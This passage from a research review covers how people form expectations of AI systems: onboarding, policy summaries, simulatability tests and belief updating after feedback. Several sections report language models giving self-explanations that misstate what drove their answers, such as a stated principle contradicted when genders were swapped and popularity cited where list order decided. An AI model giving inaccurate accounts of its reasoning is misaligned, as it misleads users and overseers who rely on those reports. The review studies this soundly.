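Full onboarding raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points over using the AI without onboarding. But it was only 2.2 points better than practice on examples from another method, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 50 people in each group. The experiment is therefore good evidence for onboarding in this task, but not for the new regions or their descriptions in particular.

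The same approach had no effect when people answered multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5. They got 75.0% right without onboarding and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was much better than people working alone (73% compared with 53%), so there was less to gain from overriding it. Each AI answer also came with a one-sentence explanation, which often indicated uncertainty.

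### Teaching people where language models fail

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why onboarding had failed for the exam questions. One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. To check this, they sorted questions into groups, such as school subjects, and calculated two figures for each group:

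coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group.

Suppose a model makes 50 errors, 15 of them in a group of 40 questions. The group's coverage is 30% (15 of the 50 errors), and its error ratio is 0.6 (15 errors to 25 correct answers). The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

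On a set of school math problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. If this pattern holds for other models, lessons about broad weak spots will correct a smaller share of mispredictions as models improve.

There was stronger evidence for another possibility, that the 2023 method had described the patterns badly. The researchers rated how well its descriptions matched known patterns in GPT-3.5's errors, on a scale from 1 to 5. The descriptions scored 2.4 for math questions and 2.7 for health questions. When the researchers instead showed GPT-4o all the errors and asked what they had in common, its descriptions scored 4.5 for math and 3.5 for health.

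Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the 2023 experiment had measured the wrong thing. A person who learns that an AI will get a question wrong may still not know the answer, so their expectations can improve without their score improving. The researchers therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. Participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and answered the same 20 questions again.

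Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating the AI's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). However, the study had no control group, and seeing the questions twice may have helped. The measure also partly reflects reliance, because people who have no idea of the answer may choose to use the AI even if they expect it to fail.

The accuracy of participants' expectations fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning, apparently because participants applied descriptions that did not fit. On questions that matched none of the descriptions, accuracy rose from 0% to 63%. Participants may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the AI was reliable, as people seemed to do in Cabrera and colleagues' trial of behavior descriptions.

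Single examples are especially risky with language models because their answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 30% of the time. One example has a 70% chance of showing no refusal, and five examples still have a 17% chance (0.7⁵). In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who work with language models often described sampling many outputs to judge their diversity, correctness or style.

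### Policy summaries

For an agent that plays a game or controls a robot, an example is a moment of its behavior. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in every situation. Nobody can watch the agent in every situation, so a policy summary shows a selection of moments.

The best-known algorithm for this is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018. It selects moments when the agent's choice matters most. Many agents estimate the total future reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*), from taking action *a* in situation *s*. HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a situation as the gap between the best and worst actions:

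importance(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*).

In a maze game, this gap is small in an empty corridor but large next to a monster, where a wrong turn ends the game. The viewer therefore sees clips of narrow escapes from monsters instead of long walks through empty corridors.

Such summaries have helped people understand what agents can do, according to *I Don't Think So* (2021), but they can fail when people want to compare two agents. If both are good at escaping monsters, their summaries may look alike even if one is far better at the rest of the game. The paper proposes showing situations where the agents would act differently, which applies the idea of contrasting pairs to whole agents.

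A good summary also depends on how viewers predict the agent's behavior in situations they have not seen. They might infer the agent's goal and predict what would serve it, or assume that the agent will repeat what it did in a similar situation. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people reason differently in different contexts, and that choosing examples to suit their reasoning can improve their performance. This is a problem for the 2021 method of Mozannar and colleagues, whose simulated learner always generalizes by similarity.

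Showing each agent's typical behavior can be misleading when several agents work together. Suppose each of two robots goes through the left door 60% of the time, but they both go left only 20% of the time because they try to avoid each other. A summary of each robot's most likely choice would show both going left, which rarely happens.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a test of this problem with 20 participants, who each used two kinds of summary. One displayed every agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side, and the other was designed to show how the agents coordinated. Participants answered questions about coordination better when they used the summary designed to show it.

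### Behaviors that are hard to learn from examples

Even well-chosen examples may not help if people cannot recognize the pattern in them. Popowski and colleagues designed their experiment with 25 ranking algorithms to find out which patterns people can recognize. They theorize that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact, and aligned. An algorithm is available if the concept behind it comes to mind easily in that setting, compact if people can think of it as a single concept, and aligned if it applies the concept much as the user would.

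The researchers included algorithms for every combination of conditions met and failed. The table shows examples that fail only one.

| Condition failed | Example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Ranks posts by the share of commas in their punctuation | Few people would think of looking at commas |
| Compact | Ranks some posts by good writing and others by bad writing, depending on their likes | The rule does not form a single familiar idea |
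| Aligned | Ranks posts by likes, then swaps some at random | Some posts are not where their likes would put them |

Participants predicted the five algorithms that met all three conditions with 85% accuracy on average, compared with 54% for the other 20. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the others. Meeting only one or two conditions brought no significant benefit.

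People who did not recognize the pattern tended to assume a familiar one. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% believed it used them. More than 50 participants responded to wrong answers during practice by adding features to their theory. Some ended up with a list such as views, retweets, date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, with no idea how the features combined. Such a theory is hard to disprove but hard to use for prediction.

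These results suggest that developers should not rely on examples alone to teach an unfamiliar rule. Telling users that "posts with a larger share of commas rank higher" might work much better, because it gives them the concept. Popowski and colleagues recommend this kind of user education, but they never gave participants a description, so the experiment does not show how much it would help.

Words may be less useful when the other conditions aren't met. A description of a complicated rule may be too long to remember or apply. If an algorithm uses an unusual but consistent standard for what makes a post "caring", examples could help people learn how that standard differs from their own. If it makes random errors, people can learn how often to expect them but can't predict which posts it will get wrong.

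### Whether the three conditions are necessary and sufficient

The average results for all 25 algorithms fit the theory, but they support "if and only if" less strongly than they seem to. The evidence that the conditions are sufficient comes from five algorithms in one setting. The test was also fairly easy, because each question compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Someone with roughly the right idea could do well without being able to predict the order of posts ranked closer together.

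People could also score well without recognizing the intended concept. In 85% of the pairs, the less toxic post also ranked higher for writing quality. Across the five algorithms that met all the conditions, only 61% of participants described the rule correctly or nearly so.

An earlier version of the experiment produced a possible counterexample to the claim that all three conditions are necessary. People predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. Many participants had used other features that happened to give similar rankings. Accuracy fell in a follow-up with posts chosen to remove these overlaps.

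This supports the researchers' explanation, but they left the algorithm out of the main experiment, partly because it was a borderline case of compactness. Borderline cases are the most likely to show where the theory fails. The main experiment also still had overlaps between rules. One participant scored 87% on a complicated combination of likes, retweets and views by choosing the post with fewer words. People can therefore sometimes predict an algorithm that fails one of the theory's conditions.

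Another problem is that the researchers decided for themselves which conditions each algorithm met. If "available" means that people will notice a concept, it is hardly surprising that they fail to predict algorithms based on unavailable concepts. Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring availability more independently by showing people a feed, asking them to list rules that might explain it, and counting how often they list the real rule. Adding random errors also lowers the best possible score, so the test design caused some of the failures attributed to poor alignment.

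The three conditions are best understood as a guide to what people can learn from examples in about 20 minutes without help. People may learn more over weeks of use, and they can also pick up theories from one another. A rule that new users would not think of may become common knowledge once someone works it out.

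## Explanation studies that test whether users can predict the model

Users who see only examples have to work out a system's pattern, while an explanation gives them a reason for a particular output. If the reason is accurate, it should help them predict the output in similar cases. Suppose an AI system flags a patient as likely to have heart disease and gives the patient's age as the reason. A doctor who believes this will expect a different result for a much younger patient with the same symptoms, and researchers can check whether that prediction is correct.

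### Measuring what an explanation adds

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output. In a forward simulation test, people study some of the model's outputs and then predict its outputs on new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see one input with the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of that input, such as the same patient at a different age.

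People may predict a model well without any explanation, so researchers measure the simulatability gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation.

Gains are hard to compare between tasks, because someone who is already right 95% of the time can improve by at most 5 points. The normalized gain therefore divides the gain by the largest possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation).

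If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 points and the normalized gain is 27% (0.08/0.30). A rise from 90% to 98% is also 8 points, but the normalized gain is 80% (0.08/0.10). A negative value means the explanation made predictions worse. When people's predictions are almost perfect before they see the explanation, the denominator is tiny, so a few lucky guesses can change the normalized gain a lot.

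Both measures are net figures, so a gain doesn't show how often explanations mislead people. If correct predictions rise from 70 to 78 out of 100, the explanations may have corrected eight wrong predictions and done no harm, or corrected 18 and made ten correct ones wrong.

A poorly designed test can also exaggerate the gain. LIME, a popular method that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output, usually reveals the output as well. People who see a LIME explanation of a test case can copy that output, so the explained cases have to differ from the test cases. If the model is usually right, people can also score well by answering the question themselves, without thinking about the model.

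### Early studies with people

Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid both problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of small neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They made each prediction first without explanations and then with them. The networks were right in only half of the forward test cases, so knowing the correct answer did not help students predict the output.

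The researchers tested five kinds of explanation, and only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised users' accuracy in predicting the model by 11 points on the income task, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised it by almost 10 points in counterfactual tests. Even these results are uncertain, because the researchers made 20 such comparisons and about one would look significant by chance if no explanation had any effect.

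An accurate explanation can fail to help users predict a model. For a review that called a film "bittersweet", one method identified that word as the reason for the network's positive label. The edit replaced the word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied, and the students could not tell from it how the network would label the new version. Across all the methods, seven of 13 predictions for this review were right.

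The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies, similarly found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better but had mixed effects on objective tests of understanding.

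People who can predict a model better may still not use it better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants either saw its formula or did not. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the versions gave the same price, so the conditions differed almost only in what participants knew about the model.

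In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's price most accurately. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were. Participants who saw all eight features and their weights predicted the model's price least accurately, even compared with those who saw no formula.

The formula also made people worse at correcting a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

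Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In their last experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. Much like a behavior description, the note drew attention to a type of case where the model needed checking. A formula contains the same information, but users have to notice when it leads to an absurd result.

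### When a language model explains its own answers

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a formula but may not describe what led to the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations still help people predict a model's answers. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The volunteers then made predictions when they could also see GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

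Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%. With about 700 predictions scored in each round, that is around 15 more correct predictions, which could be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

Confidence rose by more than a quarter of its scale's range while accuracy barely changed. The two were measured on different scales, so these figures don't show exactly how overconfident the volunteers became, and some of the extra confidence may have come from having already thought about the questions once. But people who feel surer for no good reason are less likely to check what the AI does, so an explanation of this kind could leave them worse off than no explanation.

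The results depended on how the follow-up question differed from the original.

| Change to the question | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker quantity | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Related word | A car becomes a sports car | 76% | 80% |
| Added context | A possible pet turns out to be a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
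| Changed assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Follow-up written by an AI model (average of three sets) | Varied | 53% | 53% |

Explanations raised accuracy most where the volunteers were already doing well. When the follow-up changed an assumption, their predictions were less accurate than a coin flip, even with the explanation. The volunteers may have expected GPT-4 to repeat its first answer when the new assumption had reversed it.

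The volunteers' written reasons suggest when explanations are useful. One explanation mentioned a program that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to infer how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether students are guaranteed lunch. The explanation contained a criterion that also settled the follow-up question.

Other explanations did not help volunteers predict the model's answers. When the follow-up question was nearly a paraphrase of the original, volunteers expected the same answer even without the explanation. In a question about buying a Boeing 737, GPT-4's explanation covered what would happen "if all conditions align", but the follow-up changed one of the conditions, so the volunteer was unsure whether GPT-4 would still answer the same way.

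Some explanations misled volunteers because they included a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. In cases like this, volunteers changed a correct guess to a wrong one. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how often each kind occurred.

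### Larger tests with AI predictors

Testing explanations on people is slow, so many researchers now ask another AI model to make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used five AI predictors to test the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases and collected predictions with and without explanations, more than a million in total.

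The cases came from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The second case in each pair usually differed from the first in one or two features. Most pairs were real records, because artificial edits can produce impossible patients or nonsensical questions.

Explanations improved predictions on average for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models gave less useful explanations, but among the leading commercial models, larger ones were not consistently better. Randomness in the models' answers limits how well anyone can predict them, but it explained only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have had a normalized gain of about 78%, while the measured gain was 36%.

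The normalized gain was 43% for diabetes cases and only 6% for moral dilemmas. The second figure comes from one collection of dilemmas, but it suggests that explanations may be least useful for choices without a correct answer, where people most need help predicting what a model will do.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although someone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue again.

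Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. Some of those cases may have been hard to predict even without the explanation. Still, users can't tell a misleading explanation from a helpful one by reading it, and an average gain in accuracy does little to protect them when a single wrong prediction could cause serious harm.

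The researchers also replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer, such as a Claude model's explanation in place of a GPT-5 model's. The models' own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. For GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, though about nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasoning that another capable model could supply.

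### Why AI predictors cannot stand in for people

Explanations seem to help AI predictors far more than they help people. Hong and Roth also gave their task to two AI predictors. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison is rough, because the AI results also cover explanations from two other models. The AI predictors could also decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from answering more often.

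On the questions that people answered, the AI predictors' predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

The gap likely has several causes. An AI predictor reads every explanation in full and doesn't get tired or bored. It may also have learned from much of the same text as the model it is predicting, so it may share assumptions that a human reader lacks. People also make the projection errors that He and colleagues measured, which an explanation would have to overcome.

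An explanation can improve people's predictions more than it improves an AI predictor's. A strong AI predictor may gain little because it already predicts well, while a person who starts with wrong expectations has more room to improve. AI predictors can make it practical to screen thousands of explanations, but researchers need to test an explanation with users before claiming that it corrects users' expectations.

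### Which explanations help an AI predictor

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared several kinds of explanation on the same task. Three small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

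| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by an AI | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential single word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent rewrites were easier to read than the quoted sentences but much less useful, so a user who judged explanations by how well they read would have chosen the worse ones.

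Step-by-step reasoning worked best, but much of the information in it was about the passage rather than the model. When GPT-5 mini used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models, it gained 18 points, compared with 24 when it predicted Llama 3 itself. In the researchers' earlier study of yes/no questions, step-by-step reasoning had no advantage over later justifications. The best format therefore seems to depend on the task, and only tests with people can show which format suits them.

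### Training models to explain themselves

These studies used fairly tidy cases. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for surprising behavior in response to real user requests and tested what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a programming function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The original names suggested a range that the code didn't produce.

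This method can expose plausible explanations that lead to wrong predictions. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had to pick shows from a list and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses. A user who believed the stated reason would have expected the order not to matter.

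The researchers then asked AI predictors whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. The predictors read the original conversation, either alone or with the model's explanation of its behavior. Explanations from ordinary models did not help either weak or strong predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the earlier tests used structured records, while theirs used odd behavior in open-ended conversations.

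Next, they trained two models on tens of thousands of explanations backed by experiments of this kind. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. The explanations had become confident and specific but were often wrong. A weak predictor could still benefit from a hint about where to look, but a strong one already predicted well from the conversation alone, so believing a false detail was more likely to make its predictions worse.

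This test didn't include people, so it is unclear which kind of predictor they resemble. An experienced user might be at more risk than a beginner, because the explanation could lead them to abandon a sound prediction, as it did for some volunteers in the GPT-4 experiment. Training a model to give more detailed explanations is therefore not a safe way to correct expectations unless someone also checks that the details are true.

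Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a specified edit would change their behavior. They improved substantially and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behavior as well as that model did. This suggests that the improvement came from evidence about past behavior, with no sign of the special self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported.

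### Past choices and stated reasons

A model's past behavior can also predict its preferences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four small language models, each with and without extended reasoning, on choices between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Every choice involved a trade-off with no obvious correct answer.

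The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of [weight × (A's rating − B's rating)].

Suppose the constant is 0, and a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, drug B is medium on both, and the drugs are otherwise equal. Efficacy adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing A and safety subtracts 1, leaving 0.5. The model should therefore choose A about 62% of the time, with efficacy as the deciding attribute.

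The fitted equations predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. Perfect prediction was impossible, because the models often changed their choices when the researchers reordered the options or asked again. But the attribute the models named as most important matched the equation's deciding attribute only 61.0% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their answers weren't random.

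Some of the mismatches mean little, because either answer is reasonable when two attributes contribute almost equally. When one attribute stood out most clearly, models named a different one in only 11% of cases, compared with 42% when the top two were closest.

Freedman and Toni tested which was the better guide by removing one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the equation and the model's stated reason disagreed. Removing the attribute the equation identified changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one in the stated reason changed it in 36%. Someone who wants to know what would change a model's choice should therefore give more weight to its past choices than to its stated reason.

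A developer could publish such weights in a model card, but Freedman and Toni did not test whether people can use them to predict a model. In the apartment experiments, people predicted the price model best when they could see two weights and worst when they could see eight. A sentence such as "this model usually prefers a more effective drug to a safer one" might work better, although it would leave out the cases in which a large difference in safety outweighs a small one in efficacy.

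## Repeated-use experiments on learning from outcomes

People who use an AI system repeatedly can correct their expectations by observing the outcomes. Feedback on whether the AI was right helps them judge how often it succeeds. For choices without a correct answer, they can improve their predictions only by seeing what the AI chose.

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, participants played a beauty contest against ChatGPT and Claude, in which the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Some participants picked zero because they expected the models to reason their way to that answer. Both models picked 50. With picks of 50, 50 and 0, the target is 22.2, so the player who picked zero would win anyway. If such players learned only that they had won, they might conclude that they had predicted the models well. Participants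 saw the models' choices only at the end, so the experiment did not test whether they would have predicted better the next time.

Most studies of repeated use ask people to predict whether the AI will be right. Few ask people to predict what the AI will choose, show them its choice, and then ask them to predict again.

### How far a belief should move

Suppose a user believes that an AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get 8 of 10 answers right. The user then sees it get 5 of the next 10 right. Under Bayes' rule, the imagined and the real answers count equally:

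new belief = (imagined correct answers + observed correct answers) / (imagined answers + observed answers) = (8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 65%.

A user who updates at half this rate moves 7.5 points instead of 15, and stops at 72.5%.

A small change in belief can be correct. If a user expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 100 past answers, then seeing the AI get 5 of 10 new answers right should lower the estimate only to 77% (85/110). Researchers therefore need to know how firmly people held a belief before calling the update too small.

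### Slow learning within a task

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people make 30 decisions each with an AI assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. Participants did ten cases of each task, in varying order. In each case they chose whether to delegate, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

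To find out how firmly people held their initial beliefs, the researchers asked what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The user in the example would say about 82% (9/11) if it were right and 73% (8/11) if it were wrong. The gap between these estimates is 1/11, which implies that the initial belief was as firm as one based on ten past answers.

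Participants updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. This figure is based on 3,430 updates by people whose hypothetical answers passed strict checks. With looser checks, which allowed up to 6,560 updates, the figure was 0.47 to 0.49. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions may explain some of the shortfall, because the resulting errors in the benchmark tend to make updating look weaker than it is.

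Ten cases are also too few to show whether slow learners' expectations eventually become accurate. Suppose the AI in the example keeps getting half its answers right. A user who treats the initial belief as worth 20 answers instead of ten will expect 55% accuracy after 100 cases, and will get closer to 50% with more practice. One who always moves half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes will expect 66%, and will never get much lower however much they practice.

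Slow updating gives first impressions more influence. Before seeing any results, participants generally more inclined to trust automation expected higher accuracy, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale. Participants with higher AI literacy scores also started out more optimistic.

Correcting users' beliefs about an AI's accuracy may not change how much they rely on it. Among people with the same belief about the AI's accuracy, those who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

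### Beliefs carried into the next task

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. People whose final belief in one task was 10 points higher began the next task with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Someone who finished the image questions at 85% would start the grammar task about 12 to 17 points higher than someone who finished travel planning at 45%, even though the AI was wrong about most of the grammar.

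Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that standard is too strict. Participants thought they were using one system, and a system that does well at one task may well be better than average at others. The carry-over was harmful here because the researchers had given the assistant very different accuracies in the three tasks. Real chatbots also have uneven abilities, but how much a user should infer from one task about another depends on how closely the model's abilities at the two are related.

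### When accurate feedback makes a belief worse

People may also draw the wrong lesson from what they see. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, collected 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests and measured how hard adults found each one. A 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its performance gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest.

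Participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. They lowered it more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one, and they raised it more after a success on a hard problem. The researchers' estimates imply that the difference between easy and hard problems was about 5 points for failures and about 13 points for successes, so successes on hard problems distorted beliefs more than failures on easy ones did.

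This reasoning works for people, since someone who can't add two small numbers probably can't do calculus either. It fails for an AI whose errors don't match what people find difficult, and feedback can then make users' expectations less accurate. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and assumes the success rates below.

| | Problems easy for humans | Problems hard for humans |
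|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, as the user imagines it | 95% | 60% |
| Weak AI, as the user imagines it | 70% | 20% |
| The actual AI | 82% | 82% |

The user initially expects a 40% success rate on hard problems, the average of 60% and 20%. One failure on an easy problem cuts the probability that the AI is strong from 50% to 14% (5/35), and the expected success rate on hard problems to 26%. A failure on a hard problem would cut the probability that the AI is strong only to 33% (40/120).

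More evidence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the user watches the AI attempt 100 easy problems and get 82 right. That record is over 1,000 times more likely for the imagined weak AI than for the imagined strong one, which would fail only about five times. The user becomes almost certain that the AI is weak and lowers their expected success rate on hard problems from 40% to 20%, although the true rate is 82%. This happens even though all the feedback is accurate and the user follows Bayes' rule.

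A user who watched the AI solve 82 of 100 hard problems would make the opposite mistake, concluding that it was strong and expecting it to solve 95% of easy ones. Both users need to see how the AI does on the kind of problem they are predicting, or learn that how hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to whether the AI will get it wrong.

### Learning over 60 decisions

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested whether people could learn this from longer experience. Participants gave each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice had solved it. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% of the time on hard ones. Afterwards, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each type. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

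In one condition, the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, and its example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. Of the 59 people in this group, 55% chose the best policy and 34% used the AI for everything. In the other condition, the researchers presented the AI as a "black box" and avoided human language. Of the 58 people in this group, 73% chose the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything.

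The neutral presentation seems to have helped people judge the two types of problem separately, since their final beliefs about the AI's success on one type were unrelated to their beliefs about the other. It also made them less optimistic about the AI in general, but the difference in overuse remained when the researchers controlled for initial beliefs.

The evidence that the neutral presentation improved decisions is weaker than the evidence that it reduced overuse. In the larger first sample of 309 people, it reduced overuse but did not increase the share who chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample because they think many participants in the first misjudged which problems people found hard.

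Using the AI for everything was also a fairly small mistake. It would produce 13.2 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and only 10.1 from using people for everything. An intervention that reduced overuse by making people avoid the AI altogether would therefore have done more harm than good.

### Errors that a person would not make

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction to Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to an answer from a collection that people have checked. It can fail by giving a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful answers from real conversations, followed by two useless ones.

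For half the participants, the useless answers were misunderstandings that a person might plausibly make. For example, Dewey answered a question about which brand of car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. The other half saw stranger but equally useless answers, such as a discussion of baby food brands. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange errors than after the plausible ones, and their trust fell 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

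Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the size of the effect is uncertain.

Dewey answered most questions well, so a strange error was poor evidence that it was generally unreliable. But participants could not have known this from five conversations that the researchers had selected and that included two failures. They might also have reasoned that a question about car seats is easier to rephrase when the chatbot has at least understood the subject. The experiment shows convincingly that people react to how strange an error is, but it is harder to say how strongly they should have reacted.

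### Early errors, stated accuracy and streaks

Researchers long thought that errors damage people's confidence in algorithms more than in human experts. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people tended to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than a person, and called this algorithm aversion. Later researchers found that people preferred algorithms in some settings, such as tasks they consider objective. The timing of errors may also matter. *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) cites work by Kahr and colleagues in which people tolerated an AI's errors better if it had already built up a good record.

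In other early work that Spitzer and Holstein cite, Yin and colleagues found that telling people a model's accuracy changed how much they relied on it and how trustworthy they considered it. Users then have to combine the stated accuracy with the accuracy they observe. For example, a developer might state that a model is 90% accurate, and a user might then see it get 5 of 10 answers right. The user's estimate of its accuracy would fall to 70% (14/20) if they gave the stated figure as much weight as ten past answers, but only to 86% (95/110) if they gave it as much weight as 100.

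The stated figure deserves more weight when the user's cases resemble the developer's tests, because thousands of test results should then outweigh ten answers. If the user works in an unusual field, those ten answers may be the better guide.

A newer experiment separated people's reactions to an AI from differences in its performance by showing everyone the same 24 records of eight successes and failures. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) told some participants that the records came from an AI predicting stock prices, others that they came from a person predicting stock prices, and the rest that they came from dice rolls against an unknown threshold. Participants then decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers recruited 900 people and analyzed the responses of 810, after excluding the fastest and slowest.

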